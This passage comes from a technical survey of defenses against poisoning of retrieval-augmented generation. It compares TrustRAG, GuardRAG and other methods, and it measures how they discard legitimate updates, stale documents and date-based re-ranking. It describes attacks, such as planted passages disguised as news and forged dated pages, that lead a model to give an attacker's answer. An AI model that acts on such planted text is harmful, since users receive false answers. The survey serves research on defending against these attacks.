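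Zhou and colleagues tested TrustRAG on Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. Each cell in the table gives the percentages of correct answers without poisoning for the model alone, ordinary RAG, and TrustRAG.

| Model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 / 71 / 82 | 38 / 71 / 74 | 75 / 79 / 85 |
| GPT-4o | 76 / 76 / 84 | 64 / 82 / 84 | 80 / 81 / 89 |
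| Mistral-Nemo | 70 / 69 / 69 | 57 / 78 / 78 | 70 / 82 / 82 |

The largest gain, Llama's 11 points on Natural Questions, is probably real, because Llama also gained 6 and 14 points on that set with two other retrievers. Most of the gain comes from the model's own memory. When Zhou and colleagues removed the passage that the model writes from memory, clean accuracy fell from 82% to 64%, below ordinary RAG.

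One example of how memory helps is a question about how many seasons the TV series *The O.C.* had. After TrustRAG's first stage removed two poisoned passages, three pages were left: one about a catchphrase from the series and two about pepper spray, which is also called "OC". The model discarded all three and correctly answered from memory that there were four seasons. In its last step, it judged the "external information" trustworthy partly because it matched what the model knew, but the only passage left by then was one the model had written from memory.

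The model's memory also makes up for clean pages that the defense discards. With no poison in the collection, TrustRAG's first stage kept between 74% and 88% of the clean documents for Natural Questions, depending on the embedding model. This stage alone lowered Llama's accuracy from 71% to 65%, but adding the second stage raised it to 82%. A model's memory can replace a lost page about how many seasons a series had, but not one announcing the new head of an agency.

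The gain is useful to anyone whose questions resemble these. But GPT-4o answered 76%, 64% and 80% of the three question sets correctly without any documents, and a defense that relies on the model's memory should do well on questions the model can already answer.

### Four kinds of question

We can sort the questions in any clean test by whether the model's prior is right and whether the retrieved text supports the right answer.

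| Prior | Retrieved text | What the system should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Give the answer they share | The capital of the Habsburg empire |
| Right | Wrong or unhelpful | Keep the prior | The number of seasons of *The O.C.* |
| Wrong or absent | Right | Follow the text | The new head of the agency |
| Wrong or absent | Wrong or unhelpful | Say that it doesn't know | A drainage board chairman whom no page names |

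Let w be the share of questions of each kind and s the share of them that the system answers correctly. The first subscript is 1 if the prior is right, and the second is 1 if the text is right. Clean accuracy A is then

$$A = w_{11}s_{11} + w_{10}s_{10} + w_{01}s_{01} + w_{00}s_{00}$$

Legitimate updates all belong to the third kind, w<sub>01</sub>, along with questions on which the model has no prior to contradict. A prior check tends to raise s<sub>10</sub> and lower s<sub>01</sub>, but the published figure is the sum, so readers can't tell how much each one changed.

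For every 100 questions in Natural Questions, Llama answered 70 correctly from memory, so its prior was wrong or absent on the other 30. It got 71 right with ordinary RAG and 82 with TrustRAG. The table gives two invented breakdowns that both fit these totals.

| | Correct among the 70 Llama knew | Correct among the other 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG, first breakdown | 46 | 25 | 71 |
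| TrustRAG, first breakdown | 68 | 14 | 82 |
| Ordinary RAG, second breakdown | 65 | 6 | 71 |
| TrustRAG, second breakdown | 66 | 16 | 82 |

On questions where the model needed the documents, TrustRAG gets 11 fewer answers right in the first breakdown and ten more right in the second. In the first breakdown, ordinary RAG spoils 24 of the 70 answers (34%) that Llama got right without documents. That rate seems plausible, since the same model lost 42% of its correct answers in Yigit-Sert's test, even with passages picked to support them.

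The totals show that TrustRAG uses at least some of what it retrieves. On HotpotQA, Llama got 38 questions right alone and 74 with TrustRAG, so with TrustRAG it answered at least 36 of the 62 questions it had missed alone. Zhou and colleagues also tested TrustRAG on RAMDocs, a set of questions about people and things that share a name. A larger Llama model scored 5.8% without documents, 32.6% with ordinary RAG and 39.6% with TrustRAG. However, a model can fail these questions without firmly believing something that contradicts the right page. It may lack a fact or be unable to tell which namesake the question means.

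An average can hide a large loss. Suppose a test has 400 questions, 20 of them (5%) need an update, and ordinary RAG follows all 20 updates. A check that rejects 75% of updates, the rate that Metales and Grabenheinrich measured for their filter, loses 15 of these answers, or 3.75 points of accuracy. If the check also adds 20 correct answers on the other questions, a gain of 5 points, reported accuracy rises by 1.25 points, although the system now follows only a quarter of the updates. If 80 of the 400 questions needed updates, the same rates of loss and gain would lower accuracy by about 11 points.

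### What the test sets contain

The usual test sets probably contain almost no changes new to the model. MS-MARCO dates from 2016, HotpotQA from 2018 and Natural Questions from 2019, and the document collections that researchers search are about as old. Zhou and colleagues used models released in 2024, so the third kind of question consists mostly of old errors and gaps in the models' knowledge, as it did in Astute RAG's tests.

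Many papers also use the same questions. *PoisonedRAG* released 100 hand-picked questions from Natural Questions, with poisoned passages for each, and *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) prints the first ten. They ask, for example, which ocean the *Titanic* sank in and who won baseball's American League pennant in 2017. None of the ten answers is likely to change. The question about *The O.C.* is also on the list, which suggests that Zhou and colleagues used the same set.

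A second example from Zhou and colleagues is closer to an update. The question is where the San Jose Sharks, an ice hockey team, play. The attacker disguised a false answer as news of a move by writing that they "have started playing their matches at Levi's Stadium", a football ground. The model excluded this passage because it named the wrong stadium, which rightly counts as a success in the test. If the Sharks did move, a true report could be worded the same way, and the model would have the same reason to exclude it.

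Defenses that don't use the prior have mostly been tested on these sets too. GuardRAG (Jiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) groups similar passages and removes the most suspicious group. RAGDefender (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025, *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*) estimates how many passages an attacker planted and removes that many, starting with those most alike. TriShieldRAG screens documents as they enter the collection, ranks the retrieved ones by trust, and has three models vote on the answer. The table compares how six defenses were tested.

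| Defense | Uses the prior? | Question sets | Age of the sets | Questions | No-retrieval score in main results? | Updates separate in main results? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustRAG | Yes | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 2016–2019 | Apparently 100 per set | Yes | No |
| Astute RAG | Yes | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, BioASQ, PopQA | 2015–2023 | 1,042 in total | Yes | No, but conflicts are |
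| *RAGSentinel* | No | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 2016–2019 | 100 per set | No | No |
| GuardRAG | No | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 2016–2019 | Apparently 100 per set | No | No |
| RAGDefender | No | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS-MARCO | 2016–2019 | Not stated in the main text | No | No |
| TriShieldRAG | No | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | 2018–2019 | 100 per set | No | No |

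"Apparently" marks inferences. Zhou and colleagues state a sample size only for their speed test, but all their main scores are whole percentages. Jiao and colleagues report 900 cases across three datasets and three attacks. Si and colleagues tested SeCon-RAG, which does use the prior, on the same three datasets with five models. The main exceptions are ReliabilityRAG and RADAR, whose tests include the news questions on which Astute RAG lost much of its accuracy.

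### Clean losses without a prior check

A defense can discard true pages even if it doesn't use the model's prior, and standard clean tests can hide this too. Kim and colleagues report that RAGDefender lowered accuracy on Natural Questions by 2% with Gemini and had no measurable effect with other models. But they paired each question with one page containing the answer and four irrelevant pages, so no outdated page competed with a current one, as older pages about A would compete with the announcement of B.

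*RAGSentinel* cites its result with Mistral-7B on MS-MARCO, where its clean accuracy of 82% equals that of ordinary RAG. With Llama-3.1-8B, the same table shows its clean accuracy falling below ordinary RAG by 7 points on Natural Questions, 15 on HotpotQA and 14 on MS-MARCO. The method keeps at most half of the retrieved documents, choosing those that agree best, so it would likely remove a lone announcement among older pages.

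Jiao and colleagues went further and changed the clean documents. GuardRAG answered 90% of questions correctly, both with the original pages and after they added near-identical copies of the correct ones. When they added paraphrases instead, accuracy fell to 72%, because the paraphrases formed a tight group that looked like a coordinated attack. Real updates could cause the same problem. When an agency appoints a new head, many news sites rewrite the same press release, and GuardRAG might remove all of their articles.

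TriShieldRAG's test without poison measures attack success instead of accuracy. Of 100 questions, the system gave the attacker's answer to only 2, but it discarded a clean document on 11, mostly because it mistook differences in how the three models phrased the same fact for disagreement. Models with different knowledge cutoffs would actually disagree about a recent appointment, and the system might then discard the page that reports it.

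### How uncertain a score from 100 questions is

For a score p from n randomly chosen questions, the usual approximate 95% margin of error is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 100 questions, Llama's 82% has a margin of error of about 7.5 points, so the true figure could be from 74% to 90%. Ordinary RAG's 71% has a range of 62% to 80%.

Because the two systems answered the same questions, the comparison between them can be more precise, depending on how many answers changed in each direction. If TrustRAG corrected 11 answers and made no right answers wrong, the gain is 11 points with a margin of error of about 6. If it corrected 25 and made 14 right answers wrong, the gain is the same, but the margin is 12 and the true effect could be zero. Zhou and colleagues report only the totals. A count of the right answers that became wrong would establish how certain the gain is and begin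 to show whether the defense rejects true text.

Other results suggest that TrustRAG's gain on clean data isn't general. In Zhou and colleagues' main results, TrustRAG never scored below ordinary RAG. *RAGSentinel* tested TrustRAG with three models on questions drawn at random from the same sets, and it scored 1 to 7 points below ordinary RAG in six of nine comparisons. Llama's gain on Natural Questions was 3 points instead of 11. This was not an exact repetition, because *RAGSentinel* retrieved ten documents per question where Zhou and colleagues usually retrieved five, and its two other models were different.

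Results in the appendix to Zhou and colleagues' paper suggest a similar problem. With TrustRAG, Mistral-Nemo's score on Natural Questions fell from 79% to 70% using one alternative retriever and from 77% to 70% using another. The model also scores 70% with no documents. TrustRAG may have been replacing good retrieved answers with remembered ones, although a 9-point drop on 100 questions could also be chance.

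Repeating a test doesn't remove this uncertainty. Mohanty and colleagues found that attack success rates varied between identical runs by up to 10 points on ten questions and up to 2.3 points on 100. The smaller spread shows that the models answer the same 100 questions consistently, but not how they would do on a different 100. The margin of error also doesn't account for the hand-picking of PoisonedRAG's questions.

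Estimates from small subsets are much less precise. If 5 of 100 questions need an update and the system follows one of them, its update rate is 20%, but the 95% interval runs from about 4% to 62% (using Wilson's method, which suits small samples better than the formula above). Even a researcher who scored those five questions separately would learn almost nothing about how often the system accepts updates.

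### A better report

The missing measure is the update acceptance rate, the share of legitimate updates that the system follows in its final answer. For N updates, with q<sub>i</sub> the question, D<sub>i</sub> the retrieved documents and u<sub>i</sub> the new answer,

$$\text{UAR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\,G(q_i, D_i) = u_i\,\right]$$

where G is the whole system, including the defense. A question belongs in this sum only if the model gives a different answer without documents and at least one retrieved page states the new one. The second condition matters because a defense can't accept a page that the search never found. Researchers should run ordinary RAG on the same documents too. If it follows 85% of the updates, the defense is not to blame for the other 15%.

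If the questions cover changes from a few months after the model's stated cutoff, the no-retrieval score can be used to check the question set. A score near zero confirms that the model hasn't learned the new answers. GPT-4o scores 76% on Natural Questions without retrieval, so most of that set tests answers it has already learned. Corrections of older errors should be counted separately, since the model's priors for those errors may be weaker.

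Researchers also need to report abstentions separately. Zhou and colleagues count refusals in one test, in which an attacker plants a page to make the system decline to answer. Ordinary RAG gave the refusal the attacker wanted on 20% to 23% of the questions, and TrustRAG did so on 0% to 2%. Their other tests group refusals with other incorrect answers. The next table uses invented numbers to show what a fuller count might look like for 400 updates.

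| Final answer | Ordinary RAG | With a prior check |
|---|---|---|
| The new answer | 340 (85%, interval 81–89%) | 140 (35%, interval 30–40%) |
| The model's old answer | 30 | 200 |
| "I don't know" or a refusal | 20 | 50 |
| Something else | 10 | 10 |

Here the check costs 200 correct answers, and replaces 170 of them with outdated ones and 30 with refusals.

Grading must handle replies that mention two answers. Jiao and colleagues count a reply as correct if it contains the right answer anywhere, and an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer. In one of their tests, GPT-5 scored 99% for accuracy and 13% for attack success, so at least 12% of its replies must have contained both answers. Under this rule, "B now heads the agency, replacing A" and "one page names B, but the head is A" would both count as accepting the update, though the second rejects it. A grader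 should instead judge which name the reply gives as its answer.

The attack success rate and the update acceptance rate must come from the same version of the defense. Otherwise, a team could measure attacks with a strict threshold and updates with a loose one. The attack success rate also needs a confidence interval. GuardRAG had an attack success rate of 0% with GPT-4o on Natural Questions in one setting, but that test used 100 questions, so the true rate could be almost 4%.

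Finally, a report that gives the accuracy for each of the four kinds of question lets readers supply their own shares. A company whose prices change every week could use a large w<sub>01</sub> in the formula, and a site about ancient history could use a small one. Evaluators would need to replace the update questions regularly, because models trained in 2027 will already know about a change from autumn 2026.

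## Setting trust by the type of question

A prior check can help with questions about capitals but do a lot of damage with questions about football coaches. A defense could address this by using a router, a component that classifies each question, and letting the question's type decide how much a disagreement with the prior counts. The router would class "Who heads the agency?" as a question about a post that changes hands every few years, so a disagreement would count little against a page that names B. No published poisoning defense appears to work this way, but researchers have built several routers to save money or improve accuracy.

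### Six types of question

The table gives one possible scheme. The weights depend on how often each kind of fact changes, how often the model is right about it, and how common lies are.

| Type of question | Example | Weight of the prior | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and well known | The capital of France | High; a page that contradicts it needs strong support | Real changes are rarer than lies, and the model is almost always right |
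| Slowly changing | The head of the agency | Low to moderate, falling as the model ages | A change becomes more likely every month |
| Fast-changing | The coach of a football club | Close to none | Most contradictions are real updates |
| Rare subjects | The chairman of the drainage board | Low | The prior is often a guess, so rejecting a lie seldom produces the right answer |
| Private matters | A shop's return period | None, except to flag dangerous values | The prior describes shops in general |
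| Disputed questions | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | None for choosing a side | A good answer presents the main views |

"Slowly changing" covers a wide range. Suppose heads of agencies leave at random after five years on average, and 1% of claims are poisoned. From about 18 days after the knowledge cutoff, a page that contradicts the model about who heads an agency is more likely to be an update than a lie. For a fact that lasts 50 years on average, this takes about six months. An estimate of how long a fact lasts is therefore more useful than a class like "slowly changing".

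A question can also belong to more than one type. For example, a question about who chairs the drainage board concerns both a rare subject and a fact that changes every few years. A simple rule is to give the prior the lowest weight that any of the question's types calls for, which favors updates over protection against poisoning.

### Routers that go by fame or difficulty

In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen and colleagues describe an early router that uses the monthly Wikipedia page views of a question's subject and the kind of fact requested, such as a film's director. If the page views fall below a threshold, the system searches. Otherwise, the model answers from memory. Mallen and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of fact, choosing the value that gave the most correct answers on a set of practice questions. Their best version, in which GPT-3 wrote itself a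 background passage before answering from memory, scored 5.3 percentage points higher on PopQA than any method that treated all questions alike. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters gained much less, because they needed the search for nearly every question.

A model has probably learned the facts about a famous subject, but those facts may be out of date. This router would rely on the model's memory for the name of a famous country's president, and a threshold tuned on old answers wouldn't detect that an election had changed the answer.

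*Adaptive-RAG* (Jeong, Baek and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by difficulty instead. A small language model classifies each question by whether the main model should answer from memory, search once, or search several times. To get training labels, Jeong and colleagues ran all three methods on sample questions and labeled each question with the simplest method that answered it correctly. If all three failed, they labeled the question according to its dataset, since some datasets consist of questions that need several documents.

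The gain was mostly in speed. With FLAN-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, Adaptive-RAG scored 46.9 on F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. Searching once for every question scored 44.3. Searching repeatedly scored 48.9 but took more than twice as long as Adaptive-RAG. The classifier chose the right label only 54.5% of the time and recognized only about 31% of the questions that the model could answer from memory. With perfect labels, Adaptive-RAG would have scored 56.3.

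These labels have the same weakness as the popularity threshold. If the model's memory matches an old answer key, the question gets the label "answer from memory", even if the answer has changed since. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) adds that the labels may not suit other models, since a question that one model can answer from memory may be too hard for another.

Later tests of both approaches were disappointing. *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (Marina, Ivanov and colleagues, 2025) compared many routers using Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

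| Method | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Never search | 44.6 | 63.6 |
| Always search | 49.6 | 61.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 49.6 | 62.8 |
| Popularity router | 49.8 | 63.2 |
| Perfect routing | 60.8 | 73.6 |

The popularity router ran a search for 92% of the questions in Natural Questions and 15% of those in TriviaQA. It had mostly learned which fixed policy suited each dataset, and gained almost nothing from distinguishing between individual questions.

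Measures of the model's own uncertainty did slightly better in the same comparison, reaching up to 51.2% on Natural Questions. *Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) examined 35 methods and also found that simple uncertainty estimates were often as accurate as more complex systems and more efficient. But uncertainty is a poor guide for legitimate updates, because a model can be very sure of an outdated answer.

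### A router that reads the search results

*Retrieval Augmented Generation or Long-Context LLMs?* (2024) describes Self-Route, a method that needs no training and chooses between a few retrieved excerpts and the full documents. The model first reads the question and five excerpts, then either answers or writes "unanswerable", in which case it gets the full text. In the paper's main table, GPT-4o averaged 48.9 with Self-Route and 48.7 when it always read the full text, and Self-Route used 61% as many tokens. The running text gives slightly different averages. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about three points lower with Self-Route than with the full text.

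In Self-Route, the model judges whether the excerpts are sufficient but never compares them with its prior. The prompt restricts it to answering from the text. Self-Route could still be useful in a defense, to detect when a search has returned nothing relevant before the system falls back on memory.

### Routers that go by rate of change

How often a question's answer changes is the most relevant property for deciding how much to trust a prior. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that people wrote and sorted into four types. The answers to "never-changing" questions almost never change, those to "slow-changing" questions typically change over several years, and those to "fast-changing" questions typically change within a year. The fourth type has a false premise, such as a question about a tweet that nobody sent. FreshQA is a test set, so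 it doesn't measure any gain from routing questions by type, but its labels could train or test a router.

Pletenev, Marina and colleagues trained such a classifier in *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (2025). Linguists labeled questions from users of a chat assistant by whether the answers stay the same, and added some artificial questions with stable answers. The classifier reads only the question. It had a weighted F1 score of 0.91 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.81 for GPT-4.1 and 0.64 for random guessing.

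Pletenev and colleagues also recorded when GPT-4o chose to search the web. They could predict this choice more than twice as well from whether the answer changes over time as from any measure of uncertainty. Some commercial systems may therefore already use how quickly an answer changes to decide whether to search, but this doesn't show how much they trust what they find.

The closest precedent for the scheme in the first table comes from Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Mitigating Temporal Misalignment by Discarding Outdated Facts*. Their system first answers from memory, then predicts how long that answer is likely to stay true. It learned typical durations from a database of dated facts. If d is the duration of the fact and m is the time since the model's training, the system searches when

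$$P(d \le m \mid \text{question}, \text{answer}) \ge 0.5$$

The probability on the left is roughly the u in u/(u + a), the chance of a real change. A defense could use it directly to set the weight of the prior.

Zhang and Choi tested this on 322 questions, using models from 2018 and answers from 2021. The system got 20.5% right and searched for 45.7% of the questions. Always searching got 19.6% right, a difference of only three answers, so the system skipped more than half of the searches without a clear change in accuracy.

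### A router that goes by the kind of conflict

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) classifies the disagreement between search results. Experts sorted 458 questions, each with about nine Google results, into five types and described a suitable reply for each type. If the results don't conflict, the reply should be direct. If they give compatible parts of an answer, the reply should combine them, and if they express different opinions, it should present the debate neutrally. If some are outdated, the reply should use the latest information, and if some are false, it should ignore those.

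Without special training, five models chose the correct question type 53% to 65% of the time. The share of suitable replies rose by an average of 9 points when a model named the type before writing, and by 24 points when it was told the correct type. The gain was largest for disputed questions. When Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode named the type itself, its share of suitable replies rose from 36% to 73% on disputed questions, but only from 74% to 76% on questions with outdated or false results combined. Telling it the correct type raised the latter share to only 80%.

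A poisoning defense has to tell outdated results from false ones. This test gives little evidence that a model can, because only 5 of the 458 questions involved misinformation. Cattan and colleagues also studied only conflicts between pages, not those between a page and the model's prior.

### Routers under attack

All of these methods aim for accuracy, efficiency or better replies, and none of the papers tests its method on planted passages. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) did attack several systems that adapt their searches to the question, and found that attacks succeeded much less often. They attribute this to questions that didn't reliably trigger a search. A system that doesn't search can't retrieve false passages or legitimate updates, so it offers the same kind of protection as a very strict prior check.

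A router that reads only the user's question will give it the same type whatever an attacker plants, because in the usual attack the attacker can add documents but can't alter the question. Self-Route is more exposed because it also reads the retrieved passages, and a planted passage with a direct answer makes the question look answerable. A conflict classifier has a similar problem. If a forged page dated yesterday reports that B has replaced A, the conflict looks like one between new and outdated information, and the suitable reply to that type of conflict would name B.

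### How accurate a router has to be

For ordinary accuracy, a router can make many mistakes and still be useful. On PopQA, GPT-3 answered 24% of questions correctly both with and without retrieval, 17% only with it, and 10% only without it. A perfect router would score 51%, compared with 41% for always retrieving. The choice affects the result on 27 questions in 100, and a router could get 10 of those wrong (37%) and still match always retrieving.

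A router that switches a prior check on and off may have much less room for error. Suppose it applies the check only to questions it classes as fixed. Let s be the share of fixed questions, c the share of each type that the router misclassifies, G the gain per fixed question from the check, and L the loss per changing question. Then

$$A_{\text{router}} = A_{\text{no check}} + s(1-c)G - (1-s)cL$$

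and the router stops beating a system without a check at

$$c^* = \frac{sG}{sG + (1-s)L}$$

In one example, half the questions are about capitals and half are about football coaches. As before, the chance of a real change is 0.001 for a capital and 0.2 for a coach, and the check rejects 77% of lies and 75% of updates. If 1% of claims are poisoned, G is about 0.007 and L is about 0.142, so c* is 4.7%. The next table gives accuracy in percent for different amounts of poison. The last column compares the router with the better of two fixed policies, checking every question or checking none.

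| Poisoned claims | No check | Check everything | Router without errors | Router with 10% errors | Error rate at which the router stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.0 | 92.2 | 99.3 | 98.6 | 4.7% |
| 5% | 95.0 | 91.3 | 96.9 | 96.1 | 25% |
| 10% | 90.0 | 90.2 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 49% |
| 20% | 80.0 | 87.9 | 87.7 | 86.9 | Never helps |

When few claims are poisoned, even a perfect router gains only about a third of a point, and a few routing mistakes cancel that gain. The router is most useful when about 10% of claims are poisoned, because the check then helps on capitals about as much as it hurts on coaches. At 20%, false claims about coaches are as common as real changes, so checking everything is slightly better than perfect routing.

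The classifier from Pletenev and colleagues might not be accurate enough to help at 1% poison. If we treat its score as an error rate of about 9%, and assume that a third of its errors are changing questions that it labels as fixed (the proportion in their error analysis), the router would lose 1 or 2 answers per 1,000 compared with no check. At 5% poison, it would gain about 13 per 1,000.

An operator can improve on this by having the router apply the check only when it is at least 95% sure that the answer is fixed. At 1% poison, checking a question about a coach does about 20 times as much harm as leaving a question about a capital unchecked. The error rate the router can tolerate also depends on the mix of questions. Pletenev and colleagues estimate that 18% of the questions in Natural Questions have changing answers. If only 18% of the questions were about coaches, the router could misclassify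 about 18% of each type before it stopped helping.

### Old knowledge about what changes

The router learns from old text, so its predictions about which facts change can be out of date. Pletenev and colleagues found that their classifier treated "What is the most popular social network in the world?" as having a fixed answer. It also made errors on questions about people, because the number of books an author has written is fixed only if the author is dead, and the classifier may not have that information. Zhang and Choi note that a fact may change much sooner than predicted, and that the usual rate of change can itself shift, as with the world's tallest building.

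But a router only needs information about how often answers of a given kind change, not the current answer, and that information goes out of date more slowly. We can tell that an agency will get a new head at some point without knowing who runs it today. Even when an event is a surprise, the type of question is often clear beforehand. A router could have classed "Who is the president of Venezuela?" as changeable long before Nicolás Maduro was captured.

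A question's label can also become outdated. Vu and colleagues gave each FreshQA question a date for its next review, and expect some questions to change type. A question about how long Elon Musk has been married to his current spouse has a false premise while he is unmarried, but would become an ordinary changing question if he remarried. An operator could review the labels of common questions in the same way. This wouldn't help with unusual questions, which are better treated as changeable when the router is unsure.

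### Corrections to fixed facts

Our knowledge of a fixed fact can change. Pletenev and colleagues treat "How many species of elephants currently live on the planet?" as a question with a stable answer, and they list it among their classifier's mistakes because the classifier labeled it changeable. That label was arguably right, because biologists long counted two species and now usually count three, having divided the African elephant into two species.

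Such corrections limit the size of the class of fixed facts. Suppose 1% of claims are poisoned and the check rejects corrections as often as it rejects updates. On fixed facts, the check then does more harm than good once the model is wrong about slightly more than 1% of them. Capitals should pass this test, but the birthplaces of minor politicians probably won't, so the router should give the prior a high weight only if the fact is both stable and well known.

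Even then, several independent pages reporting the same correction should be able to outweigh the prior. The prior would still outweigh the first page to report it. The resulting delay does harm, but probably less than it would for a new agency head, because people rarely need a corrected elephant count within a week.

### The less protected class

If a router switches the check off for questions about football coaches, attackers will target those questions. Suppose they stop poisoning claims about capitals and double the share of poisoned claims about coaches to 2%. The router then scores slightly below a system with no check, because it checks only questions that nobody is attacking.

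That is a good reason not to rely on the router alone, but it doesn't justify turning the check back on for coaches. With 2% of claims poisoned, the check would save about 12 answers per 1,000 and lose nearly 150. It would save more than it lost only if nearly 20% of the claims about coaches were poisoned. An operator who learned of an attack on that scale, such as the betting fraud described earlier, could raise the weight of the prior until the attack ended.

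At other times, this type of question needs protection that doesn't depend on the prior. More correct pages can help a lot. When Zhang, Xin and colleagues added texts with the right answers to Natural Questions, the success rate of one version of PoisonedRAG fell from 62% to 11%. But the success rate of a stronger attack fell only from 88% to 50%. There may also be few correct pages in the first days after an appointment.

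The other option is to set trust by facts about the source. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes an agent memory that limits trust in a claim according to the channel it came through. Confident wording can't raise trust above that limit, because an attacker can write "confirmed" and "verified" too. No number of claims from channels with a trust level of 0.5 or less could overturn an established belief, but the guarantee failed above about 0.55. The test also assumed that someone had already rated every channel correctly. For the agency, a router could lower the prior's weight and a source limit could stop an anonymous page from replacing A, while an announcement on the agency's own site would get through.

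## Using dates, validity periods and earlier answers

In the agency example, the page was newer than the model, but sometimes the page is older. If a model's training ended after B took over, the model correctly names B, but a search can still return an old page that names A. A system that follows that page gives a wrong answer even though the page is genuine.

### When the model is newer than the page

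In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 real reversals, in which an official source replaced one answer with another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. They count an answer as poisoned only if the model was right without documents and wrong after reading an outdated one.

On the medical questions, a single outdated document flipped 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's correct answers and 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's, even without an instruction to trust it. With an instruction to follow the document over prior knowledge, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. Such instructions are common in RAG systems, and Shen and colleagues used a similar one in their baseline.

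The same instruction, used with current documents, led six open models to correct 97–100% of the medical answers they had got wrong from memory, and they kept all the answers they had got right. These systems had no defense, and their update acceptance rate was nearly perfect. The models did not distinguish between current and outdated documents, and followed both.

Larger models were no safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B changed 91% of its correct medical answers. GPT-5.5, a much newer model, first answered 83 of the 87 medical questions correctly, then changed 74 of those answers. Correct answers changed least often on software questions, at rates of 17% to 35% across four models.

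The prior is therefore useful even when nobody is attacking. Llama-3.1-8B answered 64% of the medical questions correctly from memory and 99% with a current document. With an outdated document and the instruction to follow it, its accuracy would be about 22%, because it kept only a third of its correct answers. At these rates, following documents is more accurate than relying on memory only if fewer than about 45% of the documents are outdated. For GPT-5.5 the limit is about 5%, even assuming it always answers correctly from a current document. On these questions, a model that already knows the new answers gains little from current documents and can lose many correct answers to outdated ones.

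The earlier formula for contradictions needs another term to cover this. Let o be the chance that the retrieved claim is outdated and the model already has the newer answer. Then

$$P(\text{true update} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{u}{u+a+o}$$

For the head of an agency and a model whose knowledge is six months old, the rate of true updates (u) was about 0.1. If the rate of poisoned pages (a) is 0.01 and no pages are outdated, 91% of contradictions are true updates. If the rate of outdated pages (o) is also 0.1, only 48% are.

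This suggests applying the prior check only to pages written before the model's knowledge cutoff. If an older page contradicts the model, the model may well have learned something newer, but its disagreement with a page written after the cutoff is weak evidence that the page is wrong. This rule would let through the announcement of B's appointment, but it depends on accurate dates for the page and the model's cutoff.

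### What a date tells a model

Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether models can use dates without help. They took 50 reversals for which an official source shows when the old answer stopped applying, and gave each model the old document twice. The two prompts differed only in the date of the question, which was before the change in one and after it in the other. A model that used the date properly would choose the old answer for the earlier date and the new answer for the later one.

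The table shows how much less often the models chose the old answer after the change than before it, in percentage points. A perfect score is 100.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

When given only dates, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in 6 of the 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When given a sentence stating when the old document stopped applying, Qwen switched correctly in all 50 and Llama in 47.

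The low scores in the first column are partly due to missing information. A guideline from 2015 may still be in force in 2026, and its date doesn't show whether it has been replaced. When the end of validity is stated, the model only has to compare two dates. The result is still useful because it shows that a large model will act on a validity period if given one.

Relying on a model's own judgment of validity can mean discarding true, current text. Ahmed and colleagues gave two small models dated medical recommendations and asked whether each was current or superseded. Llama-3.1-8B labeled all 87 outdated recommendations superseded, but also 39 of the 87 current ones. A filter using its labels would discard 45% of the true, current text. Qwen2.5-7B made the opposite mistake, labeling only one of the outdated recommendations superseded and most of the others uncertain.

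### Putting newer pages first

A search component can also use dates before the model reads anything. Ahmed and colleagues tested a re-ranker, a program that reorders search results, which gives each document a score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{similarity} + \text{recency}}{2} + \frac{\text{replacement}}{10}$$

Similarity measures how close the document is to the question. Recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest, and replacement is 1 if the document explicitly says it replaces something and 0 otherwise. Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. The table gives the poisoning rate in percent, first with ordinary search and then with the re-ranker.

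| Questions and model | Correct dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0 → 54.0 | 67.0 → 66.0 |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0 → 61.0 | 75.0 → 71.0 |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5-7B | 60.9 → 56.3 | 59.8 → 57.5 |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1 → 52.9 | 49.4 → 50.6 |

Correct dates reduced poisoning by 4.6 to 10.0 points, but more than half of the answers were still poisoned. In a simpler test, simply preferring the newest document had reduced poisoned answers from 16 of 66 to none for GPT-4o, and from 27 of 77 to none for Claude. The re-ranker may do worse partly because it gives dates so little weight. In a collection that spans 20 years, being one year newer adds only 0.025 to a page's score, so a small difference in wording can outweigh it. Two pages from the same year get the same recency score, so recency wouldn't help in the weeks after an appointment.

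Wrong dates were worse than no dates. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the documents incorrect dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, while ordinary search sometimes did.

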